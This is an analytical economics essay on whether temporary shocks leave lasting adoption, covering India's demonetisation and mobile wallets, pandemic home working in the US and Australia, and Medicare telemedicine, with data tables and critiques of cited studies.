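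India's cash shortage allows a test of this idea. On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, 86.4 percent of the country's cash by value, would cease to be legal tender at midnight. People had until 30 December to deposit them, but the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had printed few replacements to keep the plan secret, and it limited withdrawals. People could still move money in their bank accounts electronically. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November and kept falling in December. *Online Appendix for “Shocks and Technology Adoption”* (2023) cites a survey in the slums of Mumbai in which 88 percent of households had waited more than an hour at a bank or cash machine in the first ten days.

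Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, studied how the cash shortage affected India's largest mobile wallet. Customers pay by scanning a shop's code with their phones, and the shop later transfers the money to its bank account. In the first week after the announcement, the number of transactions grew by more than 150 percent. Cash supply improved in January and was nearly normal by February. Growth in wallet payments slowed, with a small dip in early February, but use did not fall back. Set-up costs can't explain much of this pattern, because a shop needs only a phone and a bank account, and small shops paid no fees.

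### A model with a tipping point

Crouzet and colleagues built a model in which each shop chooses between cash and the wallet. Its profits are

with cash: M

with the wallet: W + n × X

Here M depends on how much cash customers have, W is what the wallet earns if no other shop uses it, X is the share of shops that use it, and n is the strength of the network effect. Other shops matter because they give customers a reason to install the app. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, find that businesses with younger customers have stronger incentives to accept mobile payments.

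If M is 1 in normal times, the estimates are W = 0.974 and n = 0.062. A shop that is the only one using the wallet therefore earns 2.6 percent less than it would with cash, but if every shop uses the wallet, each earns 3.6 percent more. The wallet and cash are equally profitable when about 42 percent of shops have joined (0.026 / 0.062). Below that level, a shop that considers only its current profits stays with cash, even though all shops would earn more if they switched together.

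A cash shortage lowers M and can make the wallet the better choice even with few other users. But shops in the model can't switch whenever they like. The chance to change comes every six months on average, so a shop that joins during the shortage may be left with the wallet long after cash has returned. A 2.6 percent fall in M is therefore too small. For a shop that expects nobody else to join, the fall has to be at least

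(1 − W) × (1 + θ / (r + k))

In this formula, θ is the monthly rate at which cash recovers, k is the monthly rate at which shops get a chance to switch, and r is the monthly discount rate. Crouzet and colleagues assume that 90 percent of the shortage disappears in three months, which makes θ about 0.77. With k at 0.166 and r at 0.009, the required fall is about 14 percent. They estimate the actual shock at 21.5 percent.

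After the first shops join, the return of cash makes the wallet less attractive, while the growing number of users makes it more attractive. If enough shops join in time, the network passes its tipping point. The wallet then remains worthwhile when cash is back to normal, and the network keeps growing without a further push. If too few join, shops gradually return to cash. The tipping point need not be exactly 42 percent, because a shop that expects others to follow may join earlier. Higgins, who studied debit cards in Mexico, similarly argues that if shops adopt only once enough customers have cards, a push has to be large and concentrated in one local market to bring them in.

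The model predicts that the number of users should stay higher after the shortage, that new shops should continue to join at a faster rate than before, and that the lasting effect should be larger where the wallet was already more common (state dependence). A higher number of users alone would be weak evidence of network effects. Crouzet and colleagues show that a one-off joining cost could also keep existing users from leaving, but it would give no new shops a reason to join once cash was back, and the response would not depend on how many shops had joined earlier.

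### Districts with less cash and districts near wallet users

To test the predictions, Crouzet and colleagues compared districts that the shortage had hit to different degrees. New notes reach the public through currency chests, which are bank branches that store and distribute cash for the central bank. People waited longer for new notes where banks with a chest held a smaller share of local deposits, so the researchers measured a district's exposure by the share of deposits held by banks without one. They could not observe local cash shortages directly, but deposits rose more in districts with higher exposure in the last quarter of 2016, as expected if people were handing in old notes and could not withdraw new ones.

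In a difference-in-differences analysis of 512 districts from May 2016 to June 2017, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with 55 percent more growth in the value of wallet payments and 20 percent more growth in the number of shops using the wallet. The gap remained after February, when cash was available again. More exposed districts continued to gain more new shops each month through the spring, which supports the second prediction. Most of the effect came from the two-fifths of districts with the highest exposure. That is consistent with a threshold below which a shortage has little effect.

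Exposed districts were smaller and more rural, so the comparison relies on statistical controls for these differences. Before November, wallet use had followed similar trends in districts with high and low exposure. Household spending temporarily fell in exposed districts, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they happened to have a spending boom.

Use grew more in districts that had more users beforehand, as state dependence predicts, but shopkeepers in those districts may simply have been keener on technology. Crouzet and colleagues therefore also looked at the distance to the nearest of nine hubs, including Delhi, Mumbai and Bangalore, where more than 500 shops already used the wallet. Customers travel between districts, so shops near a hub get more customers who have the app. Among districts in the same state, each additional 50 kilometres from a hub reduced the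 increase in the value of payments by about 19 percent. The researchers accept that distance from a hub could still reflect familiarity with technology, but it did not predict changes in the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans.

*Digital Payments and Consumption* compares shoppers within the same district and finds that digital payment use rose by 3.38 percentage points for every 10 points of earlier dependence on cash. The shortage was a bigger shock for people who had relied on cash. This finding is consistent with state dependence, because their district's long-term gain could still depend on how many shops around them accepted the wallet.

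Shopkeepers may also have learned about the wallet from one another, which could produce similar patterns. Several results suggest that learning was less important. Shops that had used the wallet before November had little left to learn, yet their transactions doubled between October 2016 and May 2017. The response was no stronger in districts where most people shared a language or had close connections on Facebook. Crouzet and colleagues also surveyed about 430 people who had taken up electronic payments during the shortage. When asked why, 75 percent mentioned growing use on the other side of the market, such as more shops accepting the payments, while 56 percent mentioned the lack of cash and 44 percent mentioned learning from friends or family. The respondents came from an online platform for paid tasks and probably do not represent India as a whole.

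The shortage also increased the use of debit cards, which are harder to adopt because a shop needs a card terminal and a customer has to wait for a bank to issue a card. *Cash Is King* (Agarwal, Kulkarni and Ritadhi, 2023) analysed payments made in shops with RuPay, an Indian debit card, comparing areas by their distance from a currency chest. Payments rose by 12 percent in areas hit by the shortage. Each additional kilometre from a chest raised card payments by 0.6 percent over the first three quarters and by 1.3 percent over six quarters, by which time cash withdrawals had recovered.

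The shortage did not lead shops to install more terminals, however. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the increase came from people who already had access to cards and grew used to paying with them. The increase occurred only in areas that already had many terminals and bank branches. A lasting shift can therefore happen without a growing network, and it may depend on the equipment already in place as well as the number of existing users.

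### How much the network effect added, and how long a shock should last

Crouzet and colleagues estimate that the shortage raised the share of small shops using the wallet by about 4 percentage points by the end of December and 6.5 points by the end of May. If use would hardly have grown without the shortage, the retention ratio measured from December is above 160 percent, because the shortage's effect on use kept growing after the worst of the crisis. When they removed the network effect from the model by setting n to zero, adoption followed almost the same path for the first three months but then began to decline. By the end of May, the increase was smaller by about 3 points, or roughly 45 percent.

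The estimate that the network effect accounts for 45 percent of the adoption response depends on how long the shortage lasted. If cash was less useful to shops for longer, more of the later adoption was a direct response to the shortage and less of it came from the network effect. When Crouzet and colleagues assume that 90 percent of the shock took 240 days to disappear instead of 90 days, the network effect's share falls to about 25 percent. Agarwal and colleagues write that the most severe part of the shortage lasted until April 2017. On that timing, 45 percent is probably too high.

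Crouzet and colleagues also used the model to examine whether a different shortage with the same total cost would have produced more adoption. They measured the cost as the total fall in cash-based business over time, with later losses counting slightly less. The table shows their results after three years. The half-life is the time it takes for half the shortage to disappear.

| Simulated shock | Initial size | Half-life | Average rise in adoption | Spread across districts (standard deviation) |
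|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated for 2016 | 21.5% | 0.9 months | 6.4 points | 18.6 points |
| Chosen for the highest average | 14.2% | 1.4 months | 8.8 points | 23.6 points |
| About half the size, twice as long | 10.7% | 1.9 months | 7.8 points | 19.9 points |

A shock half as large that lasts twice as long raises long-term adoption by about 20 percent. Crouzet and colleagues write that it also reduces the differences between regions, which is true only relative to average adoption. In their results, the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 2.6 times the average but rises slightly in absolute terms, from 18.6 to 19.9 points. The model also fits the data worst on the spread between districts, so this part of the simulation deserves less confidence than the result for the average.

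The formula for the required fall helps explain why the length of the shortage matters so much. If the half-life is 1.9 months, a shop that expects nobody else to join needs a fall of only about 8 percent, because it can expect to benefit from the wallet for longer. More shops also get a chance to switch before cash recovers. If 90 percent of the shortage had disappeared within one month, the required fall would have been about 37 percent, far more than the actual 21.5 percent. Adoption rises by only about 1 point in the simulation of such a short shortage, compared with about 4.5 points when the shock is half as large but its length is unchanged.

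This does not make a long cash shortage good policy, because the simulations count only adoption, and Crouzet and colleagues cite an estimate that demonetisation reduced output by about 3 percent. The results are more relevant to a government subsidising a technology with network effects, which must choose how to spend a fixed budget: a large payment for a short time or a smaller one for longer. A brief subsidy may work in places that already have many users and achieve almost nothing elsewhere.

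### Why cash came back

Demonetisation seems to have had no lasting effect on the amount of cash in the economy. Business Standard's *Demonetisation, 10 years after* (2026) puts cash at 12.08 percent of GDP in 2015–16 and 12.06 percent in 2025–26, and concludes that nothing changed. In rupees, cash holdings have more than doubled since the announcement, to 42.55 trillion, according to Business Today's *10 years after note ban, India’s cash holdings more than double* (2026).

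Cash withdrawals recovered more than four-fifths of their fall within months. Ghosh, in *The de-digitisation of India*, reports that people withdrew 2.55 trillion rupees from cash machines in October 2016, 0.85 trillion in December and 2.27 trillion the following July. Pal and Balan (2020), in *The Return of Cash with the Declining Effect of Crisis*, followed withdrawals in one Indian state for three years and concluded that the push towards mobile payments had gradually weakened.

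But cash and mobile payments can grow at the same time, because people also hold cash as savings. The economist Kenneth Rogoff has estimated that less than a tenth of American cash is held for transactions. If the share in India were a tenth, replacing half of all cash payments with phone payments would reduce cash from 12 percent of GDP to 11.4 percent. A few years of growth in cash savings could easily offset that drop. The central bank's *Cash versus Digital Payment Transactions in India* finds that people increasingly hold cash as a precaution and a store of value, and use it less and less for payments. Total cash is therefore a poor measure of whether shops and customers went back to paying in cash. Withdrawals are a better measure, but they also include cash that people save.

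Studies of digital payments also disagree. MacroScan, an Indian economics website, reported in spring 2017 that card payments and mobile banking had peaked in December 2016 and the number of wallet payments in January 2017. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, concluded from data up to April that the initial euphoria was over but that digital payments would stay. *Digital payments in India* (Yadav and Das, 2024) covered a decade and found insufficient evidence that demonetisation had increased the use of digital payments, but found that the first COVID-19 lockdown had increased the use of some newer payment methods.

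Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Yadav and Das measured the value of digital payments relative to the money supply, which gives a large transfer between companies far more weight than the purchase of a cup of tea. If payments to small shops through one wallet made up 1 percent of the value of all digital payments and then tripled, the total would rise by only 2 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Thousands of shops could have permanently changed how they take payments without visibly affecting the national figure, so insufficient evidence of an effect doesn't show that there was none.

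A single company's records can also overstate the growth of digital payments, because some customers may have switched to its wallet from a card or a rival app. Such switching is unlikely to explain most of the early growth, since the company had few competitors and card payments were rising too. Crouzet and colleagues also checked central bank data on all mobile wallets, which continued to grow quickly until at least the end of 2019, but those data don't show how much of the growth was due to the shortage.

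Every district had some shortage, so the district comparison leaves out the effect common to all of them (the missing intercept problem). National totals include that effect but also reflect everything else that changed in India at the time.

### The launch of UPI

The most important of these other changes was the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a state-backed system that lets people send money by phone directly between bank accounts, even at different banks. India introduced it in 2016, the same year as demonetisation. *Ten years after demonetisation, puzzles persist between cash and clicks* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that digital channels now account for more than 98 percent of payments by both number and value, evidently excluding cash. Comparing payments now with those before 2016 would attribute to the cash shortage growth that UPI could have produced on its own.

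UPI also makes the wallet records less useful over longer periods. A shop that replaces its wallet with a UPI app still accepts phone payments, but the wallet company loses a user. Counting only wallet payments would therefore understate the lasting effect, while counting all digital payments would overstate it. The company's data end in June 2017, so the district results mostly avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether harder-hit districts were still ahead several years later.

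Even if they were, the same gap would have equaled fewer years of growth in adoption once UPI sped up that growth. The shortage may also have helped UPI, because shops and customers already used to phone payments had less reason to hesitate.

Banks joined UPI at different times, which could help separate its effect from that of the cash shortage. Purnanandam (2023) used this variation to estimate how digital payments affected household income and small businesses. Researchers could similarly study the shortage by comparing districts whose main banks joined UPI at the same time but which had different amounts of cash in late 2016. If the districts with less cash still had more phone payments years later, counting wallets and UPI together, their early lead would have lasted after UPI arrived.

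## Working from home: equipment, offices and contracts

Home working may have outlasted the temporary shock that spread it partly because people's responses would be expensive to undo. For example, an employer may have given up half its offices, or an employee may have moved 60 kilometres further out. A shop that gives up a mobile wallet loses little by comparison, because it needed only a phone and a bank account to start.

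### The American figures from 2019 to 2026

Home working was spreading slowly in the United States before the pandemic. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working From Home Will Stick*, report that the share of employees who worked mainly from home rose from 0.75 percent in 1980 to 2.4 percent in 2010 and 4 percent in 2018. As a share of full paid working days, home working was about 5 percent in 2019 and jumped to 61.5 percent in May 2020. That share fell quickly until 2021 and more slowly after that. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, put it at about 26 percent in July 2026 and estimate that the rise since 2019 equals almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth.

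If the share had kept doubling every 15 years, it would have reached 6.9 percent by 2026. The actual share is 19 percentage points higher, a gap still about a third of its peak size. That puts home working about 29 years ahead of its trend, compared with 31 years in 2023.

A retention ratio of a third is probably too low, because the drop in employment inflated the peak. In May 2020, home workers made up 62 percent of those who were working but only 42 percent of everyone in the survey. If 90 percent of this group had work in 2019 and the same share has it now, and if we treat the share of days as a share of people, home workers rose from 4.5 percent of the group to 42 percent and are now at about 23 percent. That gives a retention ratio of 46 percent.

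The figures since May 2020 come from a monthly online survey, which *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) describes. Up to 10,000 residents aged 20 to 64 report where they spent each full working day of the previous week. The researchers discard the 15 percent or so who answer too fast, and another 12 percent who fail attention checks, such as an instruction to enter 33 whatever the true answer is. They weight the rest to match the official labour force survey by age, sex, education and earnings. The sample may still include too many people who are comfortable with technology.

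The figure for 2019 comes from a different source, the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did on a single day. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, criticises simply connecting older surveys to newer ones. Headline estimates for 2023 and 2024 ranged from about 15 percent to more than 35 percent, partly because the surveys counted different things. In the time-use survey for 2025, for example, 35 percent of employed people did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked, including people who also went to their workplace, according to HCAMag's *How many workers are still working from home?*.

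When Buckman and colleagues aligned the definitions, the range for 2024 narrowed to 18 to 28 percent of working days. The trend for that year was 6.3 percent, which left a gap of about 12 to 22 percentage points. The lasting shift is therefore clear, though its size is quite uncertain. In *Measuring Trends in Work from Home*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) compared six American datasets and found home working in 2024 well above its pre-pandemic level in all of them. They also checked the answers against location data from mobile phones.

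### Is the level stable?

Barrero and colleagues describe working from home as "stabilizing since about 2023", but their yearly averages show a slow decline, mostly among people who went to college.

| Share of full paid days worked at home (percent) | High school or less | One to three years of college | Four-year degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31.4 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
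| 2021 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 43.6 |
| 2022 | 20.3 | 27.6 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| 2023 | 20.1 | 25.9 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| 2024 | 20.3 | 25.1 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| 2025 | 20.8 | 23.9 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| 2026, part-year | 19.1 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 32.7 |

Among people with a four-year degree, the share of days worked from home fell by 4 points between 2023 and 2026, a drop of more than a tenth. The decline slowed from 1 point in 2024 to 0.6 points in 2025, then grew to 2.4 points in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet cover a full year and may partly reflect the season. The unweighted average of the four groups fell from 29.2 to 26.4 percent over the three years, or nearly a point a year. July's figure of 26 percent does not show whether this decline is continuing, because the monthly figures often move by two points or more.

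If the average kept falling by a point a year while the trend rose by a third of a point, the 19-point gap would close in about 14 years. Compared with the drop between 2020 and 2021, "stable" is a fair description, but "slowly declining" fits the figures for graduates better.

### How the early forecasts turned out

Barrero, Bloom and Davis based their forecast on what workers said in 2020 about their employers' plans. In a January 2021 draft, they predicted that Americans would work 22 percent of full days at home after the pandemic, and in a later version that year they lowered this to 20 percent. The actual share was about 25 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in July 2026, so both forecasts were somewhat too low.

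The draft's forecast of total home working was more accurate than the assumptions behind it. It assumed that about half of employees could work from home and would do so two days a week, which gives 20 percent of working days (0.5 × 2/5). In the year to August 2026, 62 percent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 percent split the week and 12 percent worked entirely at home. Fewer people worked from home than the draft assumed, but the fully remote group accounted for roughly half of full-time employees' home-working days.

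Salon, Conway and colleagues (2021), in *The potential stickiness of pandemic-induced behavior changes in the United States*, asked 7,613 adults between July and October 2020 which habits they expected to keep. Of the workers, 26 percent expected to work from home at least a few times a week, twice the 13 percent who had done so before the pandemic. This too was probably an underestimate, since 38 percent of full-time employees worked at home at least one day a week in 2026, although that is a lower threshold.

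These predictions held up better than the early expectations about online groceries, possibly because home working depends on employers' plans as well as employees' wishes, and both groups had months of experience by then. Salon and colleagues first asked people whether they expected to have the option of working from home. Employers' plans, as workers report them, have also matched actual practice since mid-2022, at around 1.3 to 1.5 days a week.

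### The Australian lockdowns

The American figures cannot show how much of the shift came from lockdowns, because the whole country changed at once. Australia is a better comparison because, after a six-week national lockdown from March to May 2020, each state and territory locked down only when it had an outbreak. Melbourne locked down for 112 days in 2020 after a breach of hotel quarantine, and Sydney locked down in mid-2021 because of the Delta variant. Other cities stayed mostly open.

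*A new equilibrium* compares office workers in the three Australian regions that had long lockdowns (Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory) with office workers in the other five. Those in the first group spent an average of 143 more days in lockdown. The data come from HILDA, a national survey that follows the same people from year to year and has covered home working since 2002. The sample consists of 10,127 employees aged 18 to 59 in cities with at least 100,000 residents.

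Home working had followed nearly the same path in both groups from 2002 to 2019. Between 2019 and 2021, its share of working hours rose from 8 to 59 percent in the regions with long lockdowns and from 9 to 23 percent elsewhere. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to estimate

home-working share = β₁ × (long-lockdown region in 2020–21) + β₂ × (long-lockdown region in 2022–23) + controls

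Each bracket equals 1 for the workers it describes and 0 for everyone else. The controls include occupation, industry, education, children and local commuting times, and their effects can differ before, during and after the lockdowns. The retention ratio is β₂/β₁.

| Measure of home working | Effect in 2020–21 | Effect in 2022–23 | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any home working | 19.6 points | 9.5 points | 49% |
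| Formal agreement with employer | 21.3 points | 10.2 points | 48% |
| At least 60% of hours at home | 30.8 points | 11.9 points | 39% |
| Share of hours at home | 28.0 points | 10.0 points | 36% |
| Fully remote | 29.1 points | 3.1 points | 11% |

The 10 points in the fourth row equal half a day in a five-day week. The paper's abstract describes them as 43 percent more home working relative to the other regions' 2020 level, which is not a retention ratio. Most people who had worked fully from home because of the extra lockdowns went back to the office for at least part of the week. The effect on hybrid work was about as large in 2023 as in 2022, while the effect on fully remote work still seemed to be shrinking.

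The three regions also had lockdowns of different lengths.

| Region | Extra lockdown days | Effect on share of hours, 2020–21 | Effect on share of hours, 2022–23 | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 46 | 11.2 points | 2.1 points | 19% |
| New South Wales | 90 | 24.1 points | 8.9 points | 37% |
| Victoria | 206 | 34.9 points | 12.3 points | 35% |

The lasting effect in the ACT was not statistically significant, and within the margin of error it could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6. Formal agreements to work from home were still 5.7 points more common there, so part of the change may have lasted even though hours worked from home had mostly returned to their earlier level.

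The researchers conclude that stronger, longer shocks have more durable effects. Victoria had more than twice as many extra days of lockdown as New South Wales, and its lasting effect was larger in points, but its retention ratio was no higher. The longer lockdown moved more work into the home at first, and about the same fraction of it stayed. Each extra day also added less to the lasting effect, about 0.06 points in Victoria compared with 0.10 in New South Wales. Three regions are too few to establish how long a lockdown has to be before its effects last.

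Several results suggest that home working did not grow more in Sydney and Melbourne mainly because they are large cities with long commutes. The effects were similar when the researchers compared only capital cities, or only workers with similar commuting times. Sydney has more office workers and higher office costs than Melbourne, yet the effect was larger in Melbourne, where the lockdowns were longer. Workers in the three regions were somewhat more anxious about COVID-19, but their general health was no worse. By 2022, their spending on restaurant meals and transport no longer differed clearly from that of other workers.

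The estimates leave out any effect the pandemic had on all of Australia (the missing intercept problem), so the ratio of 36 percent applies only to the extra home working that the extra lockdowns caused. The common effect was large. Home working in the less locked-down regions hardly changed between 2020 and 2023, when it was still far above the 2019 level of 9 percent. Across all office workers, 31 percent of hours were worked at home in 2023. The two groups' figures for 2021 imply an average of about 46 percent. If that was the peak, roughly 60 percent of the national gap above the trend remained in 2023.

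The results may not carry over to other countries. Among graduates in large Australian cities, each additional month of lockdown raised later home working by 0.082 days a week. Comparisons between countries, and between American states, give only 0.021 to 0.028 days. Those comparisons lack pre-pandemic data and use broader indices of restrictions, which may explain part of the difference. Even in Australia, the shift was limited to jobs that people could do at home. Outside office work, home working peaked at 9 percent of hours in 2021 and soon declined.

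### Why going back is expensive

Suppose a firm would earn £600 a year more per employee if everyone worked in the office, but would have to spend £3,000 per employee on desks, recruitment and higher pay to bring them back. Ignoring interest, a return is worthwhile only if the firm expects the benefit to last more than five years. In 2019 the firm already had the desks and the staff, so it had no reason to leave the office. A temporary shock can therefore move a firm to a new arrangement and leave it there, even if that arrangement is slightly less profitable.

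In Australia, office vacancy rates in the centres of the capitals with long lockdowns rose to 3.5 times their earlier level, while those in the other capitals were stable or fell. An employer that has ended a lease has to rent space again before it can bring everyone back. Before the pandemic, about 2 percent of advertisements for office jobs offered working from home. By early 2023, nearly a quarter did in the regions with long lockdowns and about 15 percent did elsewhere. After allowing for differences in occupation and industry, a gap of 6 to 8 percentage points remained until the end of 2024. People who accepted those jobs may leave if their employer changes the arrangement.

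Employees also made commitments. In 2022–23, home-owning office workers in regions with long lockdowns were 3.1 percentage points more likely to move house each year than similar workers elsewhere, and those who moved went about 60 kilometres further from the city centre. Renters were no more likely to move, but those who did also went further out. Fewer than a quarter of office workers moved in any one year, so relocation can explain only part of the lasting effect. Google searches for "computer monitor" and "office chair" rose during local lockdowns, which suggests that people were equipping their homes, although those who searched may not have bought anything.

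In the United States, Barrero, Bloom and Davis estimated that the average worker had spent more than 14 hours and about $600 setting up to work at home. Equipment alone is unlikely to explain why home working continues in 2026, because much of what people bought in 2020 is now old. People who replace it must find home working worth the full cost. Skills and changed expectations last longer than equipment. American workers value the option of two or three home days a week at about 8 percent of their pay on average, according to Buckman and colleagues, so withdrawing it is in effect a pay cut.

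The Australian evidence does not show how much each of these changes contributed. Empty offices, for instance, are a result of home working as well as a possible reason it lasts. The changes may also matter less than what firms and workers learned. In a revised version of their 2021 paper, Barrero and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that forced experimentation can account for more than 90 percent of the lasting American increase in home working. In the model, returning to the old arrangements would lower output per hour, counting commuting time, by 3.5 percent. If so, most firms would not want to go back even if it cost them nothing.

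The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reversal costs keep people at home, home working should decline gradually as leases come up for renewal and employees change jobs. If people have learned that working from home suits them, the decline should level off. The slow fall in home working among American graduates is consistent with reversal costs, but it could also mean that firms are still learning which jobs go better in the office.

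### Return-to-office orders and actual attendance

Half of the workers at Fortune 100 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, must now be in the office full time, according to *America's productivity boom started before AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon is among the companies that have ordered this. The Kenan Institute's *Optimizing Flexible Work for the Future* nevertheless calls the staying power of flexible work evident.

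Surveys of employees show no comparable return. The Hoover Institution reported that in October 2025 nearly 11 percent of workers were fully remote and another 25 percent worked at home some of the time. In *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), the fully remote share of full-time employees moves between 10 and 13 percent from January to May 2026, with no clear trend.

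Part of the explanation is that the largest firms employ only some of the workforce. If they employ a tenth of all workers, and half of these go from working two days in five at home to none, the national share of days worked at home falls by 2 percentage points (0.1 × 0.5 × 40). A change of that size is easy to miss in monthly figures, but it could still account for a good part of the decline among graduates since 2023 if graduates are more likely to work in the offices of large firms.

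Many employers also do not check whether employees come in. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View of Work*, found that 70 percent of American firms do not monitor whether employees meet their on-site requirements, and 75 percent do not track how much they work from home. The data cover more than 150,000 firms between November 2024 and January 2025. The firms behind the best-known orders may well be stricter than average. But an order shows what an employer wants, so it is a poor measure of home working without a count of who comes in.

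### The fuel shortages of 2026

In 2026, some authorities turned to home working again, this time to save fuel. Ukrainian strikes on oil refineries had left much of Russia short of petrol, and the authorities in Novosibirsk urged residents to work remotely and drive less (AFP, *Russians urged to work from home amid fuel crisis*, The Standard). The appeals in Siberia came after a strike on the Omsk refinery on 6 July (Rowe, 2026, *Siberia pushes citizens to work from home as Russia faces fuel shortage*). Tomsk's regional government made a similar recommendation, although the mayor of Irkutsk had already asked employers in late June to consider remote work. In October, the governor of Bali introduced a three-day home-working policy during a fuel crisis there (*Bali's Continuing Fuel Crisis*, Bali Discovery, 2026).

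Little evidence yet shows how many people followed this advice. The headline of InternetUA's *Росіян почали масово переводити на дистанційну роботу через дефіцит пального* (2026) describes a mass transfer of Russians to remote work, but the article, which cites Le Monde, mentions only recommendations and requests. It also reports that nearly 90 percent of Russian regions had experienced fuel shortages or rationing since June.

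The appeals suggest that officials now think employers can switch to home working at short notice. If they are right, the pandemic left employers with a capacity that figures on current use do not measure. A firm whose staff have all returned to the office has a retention ratio of zero, but if it has kept its laptops, software and procedures, it could send them home again far faster than in March 2020.

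A rough upper limit for this reserve in the United States is perhaps 19 in 100 people, since 42 percent of those surveyed were working at home at the peak, compared with the equivalent of about 23 percent now. The true number is probably lower, because some of these people have changed jobs or no longer have the equipment, and some could not do their work well at home in 2020. Employers' records from Novosibirsk or Bali would provide a better test if they show how many employees who had been coming in every day switched to working at home within the first week, and whether those who had worked at home in 2020 switched sooner.

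## Telemedicine: payment rules and types of care

Telemedicine use after the pandemic depended on payment rules as well as on what patients and doctors preferred. An employer and its staff can agree on home working between themselves, but a video appointment with a doctor usually also needs an insurer that will pay for it. The best-documented case is Medicare, the American federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

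### The two shocks of March 2020

Before March 2020, traditional Medicare generally paid for remote appointments only if the patient lived in a rural area. Even then, the patient usually had to take the appointment from an approved site, such as a clinic. According to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), the appointment also had to use video, only doctors and certain other professionals could bill for it, and they had to have treated the patient within the previous three years.

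In March 2020 the government waived most of these limits. Patients in cities and rural areas could speak to a clinician from home, in many cases by ordinary telephone, even if the two had never met. Clinic closures and fear of infection began the same month, so comparing 2019 with 2020 cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of the pandemic.

The following years are more informative because the two shocks ended at different times. The fear faded and clinics reopened while the rules stayed in place until September 2025, so any fall in use over those years mostly reflects the end of the emergency. The rules then lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, when their effect was easier to isolate because the pandemic was over.

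Regional differences also suggest that permission to bill was not enough to make telemedicine common. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.04 million adults with various kinds of insurance. In 2020, 40.7 percent of visits were remote in the fifth of regions with the highest use, compared with 2.5 percent in the lowest fifth, although Medicare had changed its rules in both.

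In 2019, only about 0.25 percent of visits were remote in either group of regions. The projected trend without the pandemic was therefore close to zero, so an estimate of how many years the pandemic brought adoption forward would mean little. But Medicare's rules had already begun to loosen. In 2018 Congress lifted the location limits for treating substance use disorders, and from 2020 private Medicare Advantage plans could include more remote care in their basic benefits. Without the pandemic, Congress might still have loosened the rules further, but more slowly.

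### How much use remained

The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, covers patients in traditional Medicare who received a service eligible for remote delivery. The share who had at least one such service remotely fell from 48 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2022. It was 25 percent in both 2023 and 2024, then 23 percent in 2025. A patient who has one phone appointment a year counts as much as one who has video therapy every week.

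Telehealth's share of visits fell much further, from more than 40 percent of Medicare outpatient visits in the first months of the pandemic to about 5 percent more recently, according to Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025) in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*. Kane, in *Patient-Facing Telehealth*, adds figures on Medicare spending and a survey of doctors. The last column of the table gives the retention ratio, assuming that use would have stayed at its earlier level without the pandemic.

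| Measure | Before | Peak | Later | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors whose practice uses telemedicine | 25.1% (2018) | 79.0% (2020) | 71.4% (2024) | 86% |
| Medicare patients with a remote service in a given quarter | 6.9% (early 2020) | 46.7% (spring 2020) | 12.5% (spring 2025) | 14% |
| Remote share of Medicare spending on doctors and similar professionals | about 0 | 15.6% (April 2020) | about 3% (early 2025) | 19% |
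| Remote share of Medicare outpatient visits | about 0 | over 40% (2020) | about 5% (2025) | about 12% |

Most practices that took up telemedicine still offer it, but their doctors use it for a small part of their work.

The 14 percent in the second row is probably too low, because the 6.9 percent used as the pre-pandemic level comes from the first quarter of 2020, which includes the weeks in March after the rules changed. If the true level was near zero, the ratio is 27 percent. For the same reason, KFF's statement that use is nearly twice its pre-pandemic level probably greatly understates the increase.

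Primary care settled at a similarly low level. *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) covers 411 million visits by patients with all kinds of insurance, using records from health systems that run Epic's software. Just over 8 percent of the visits were remote in July 2022. The share fell until mid-2023 and then stayed at about 6 to 7 percent, although it was just under 6 percent in October 2025, the first month of the lapse in Medicare coverage. Epic Research's *Telehealth Utilization*, which counts paediatrics separately, puts primary care at 7.3 percent in April 2026.

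### Mental health and other care

These averages combine types of care that use telemedicine at very different rates. Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*, analysed the claims of traditional Medicare patients aged 65 and over. Between January 2021 and June 2024, 43.8 percent of visits to psychiatrists and psychologists were remote. The share was 9.1 percent in a group that includes primary care and many medical specialties, and 5.3 percent in orthopaedics, ophthalmology and similar fields. Based on the study's modelled visit numbers, mental health accounts for about 9 percent of all these visits but 37 percent of the remote ones.

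McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, found a similar level for traditional Medicare patients of all ages. The remote share of mental health claims averaged 2.1 percent before the pandemic, 54.4 percent from March to December 2020, and 42.9 percent from 2021 to 2023. This gives a retention ratio of 78 percent.

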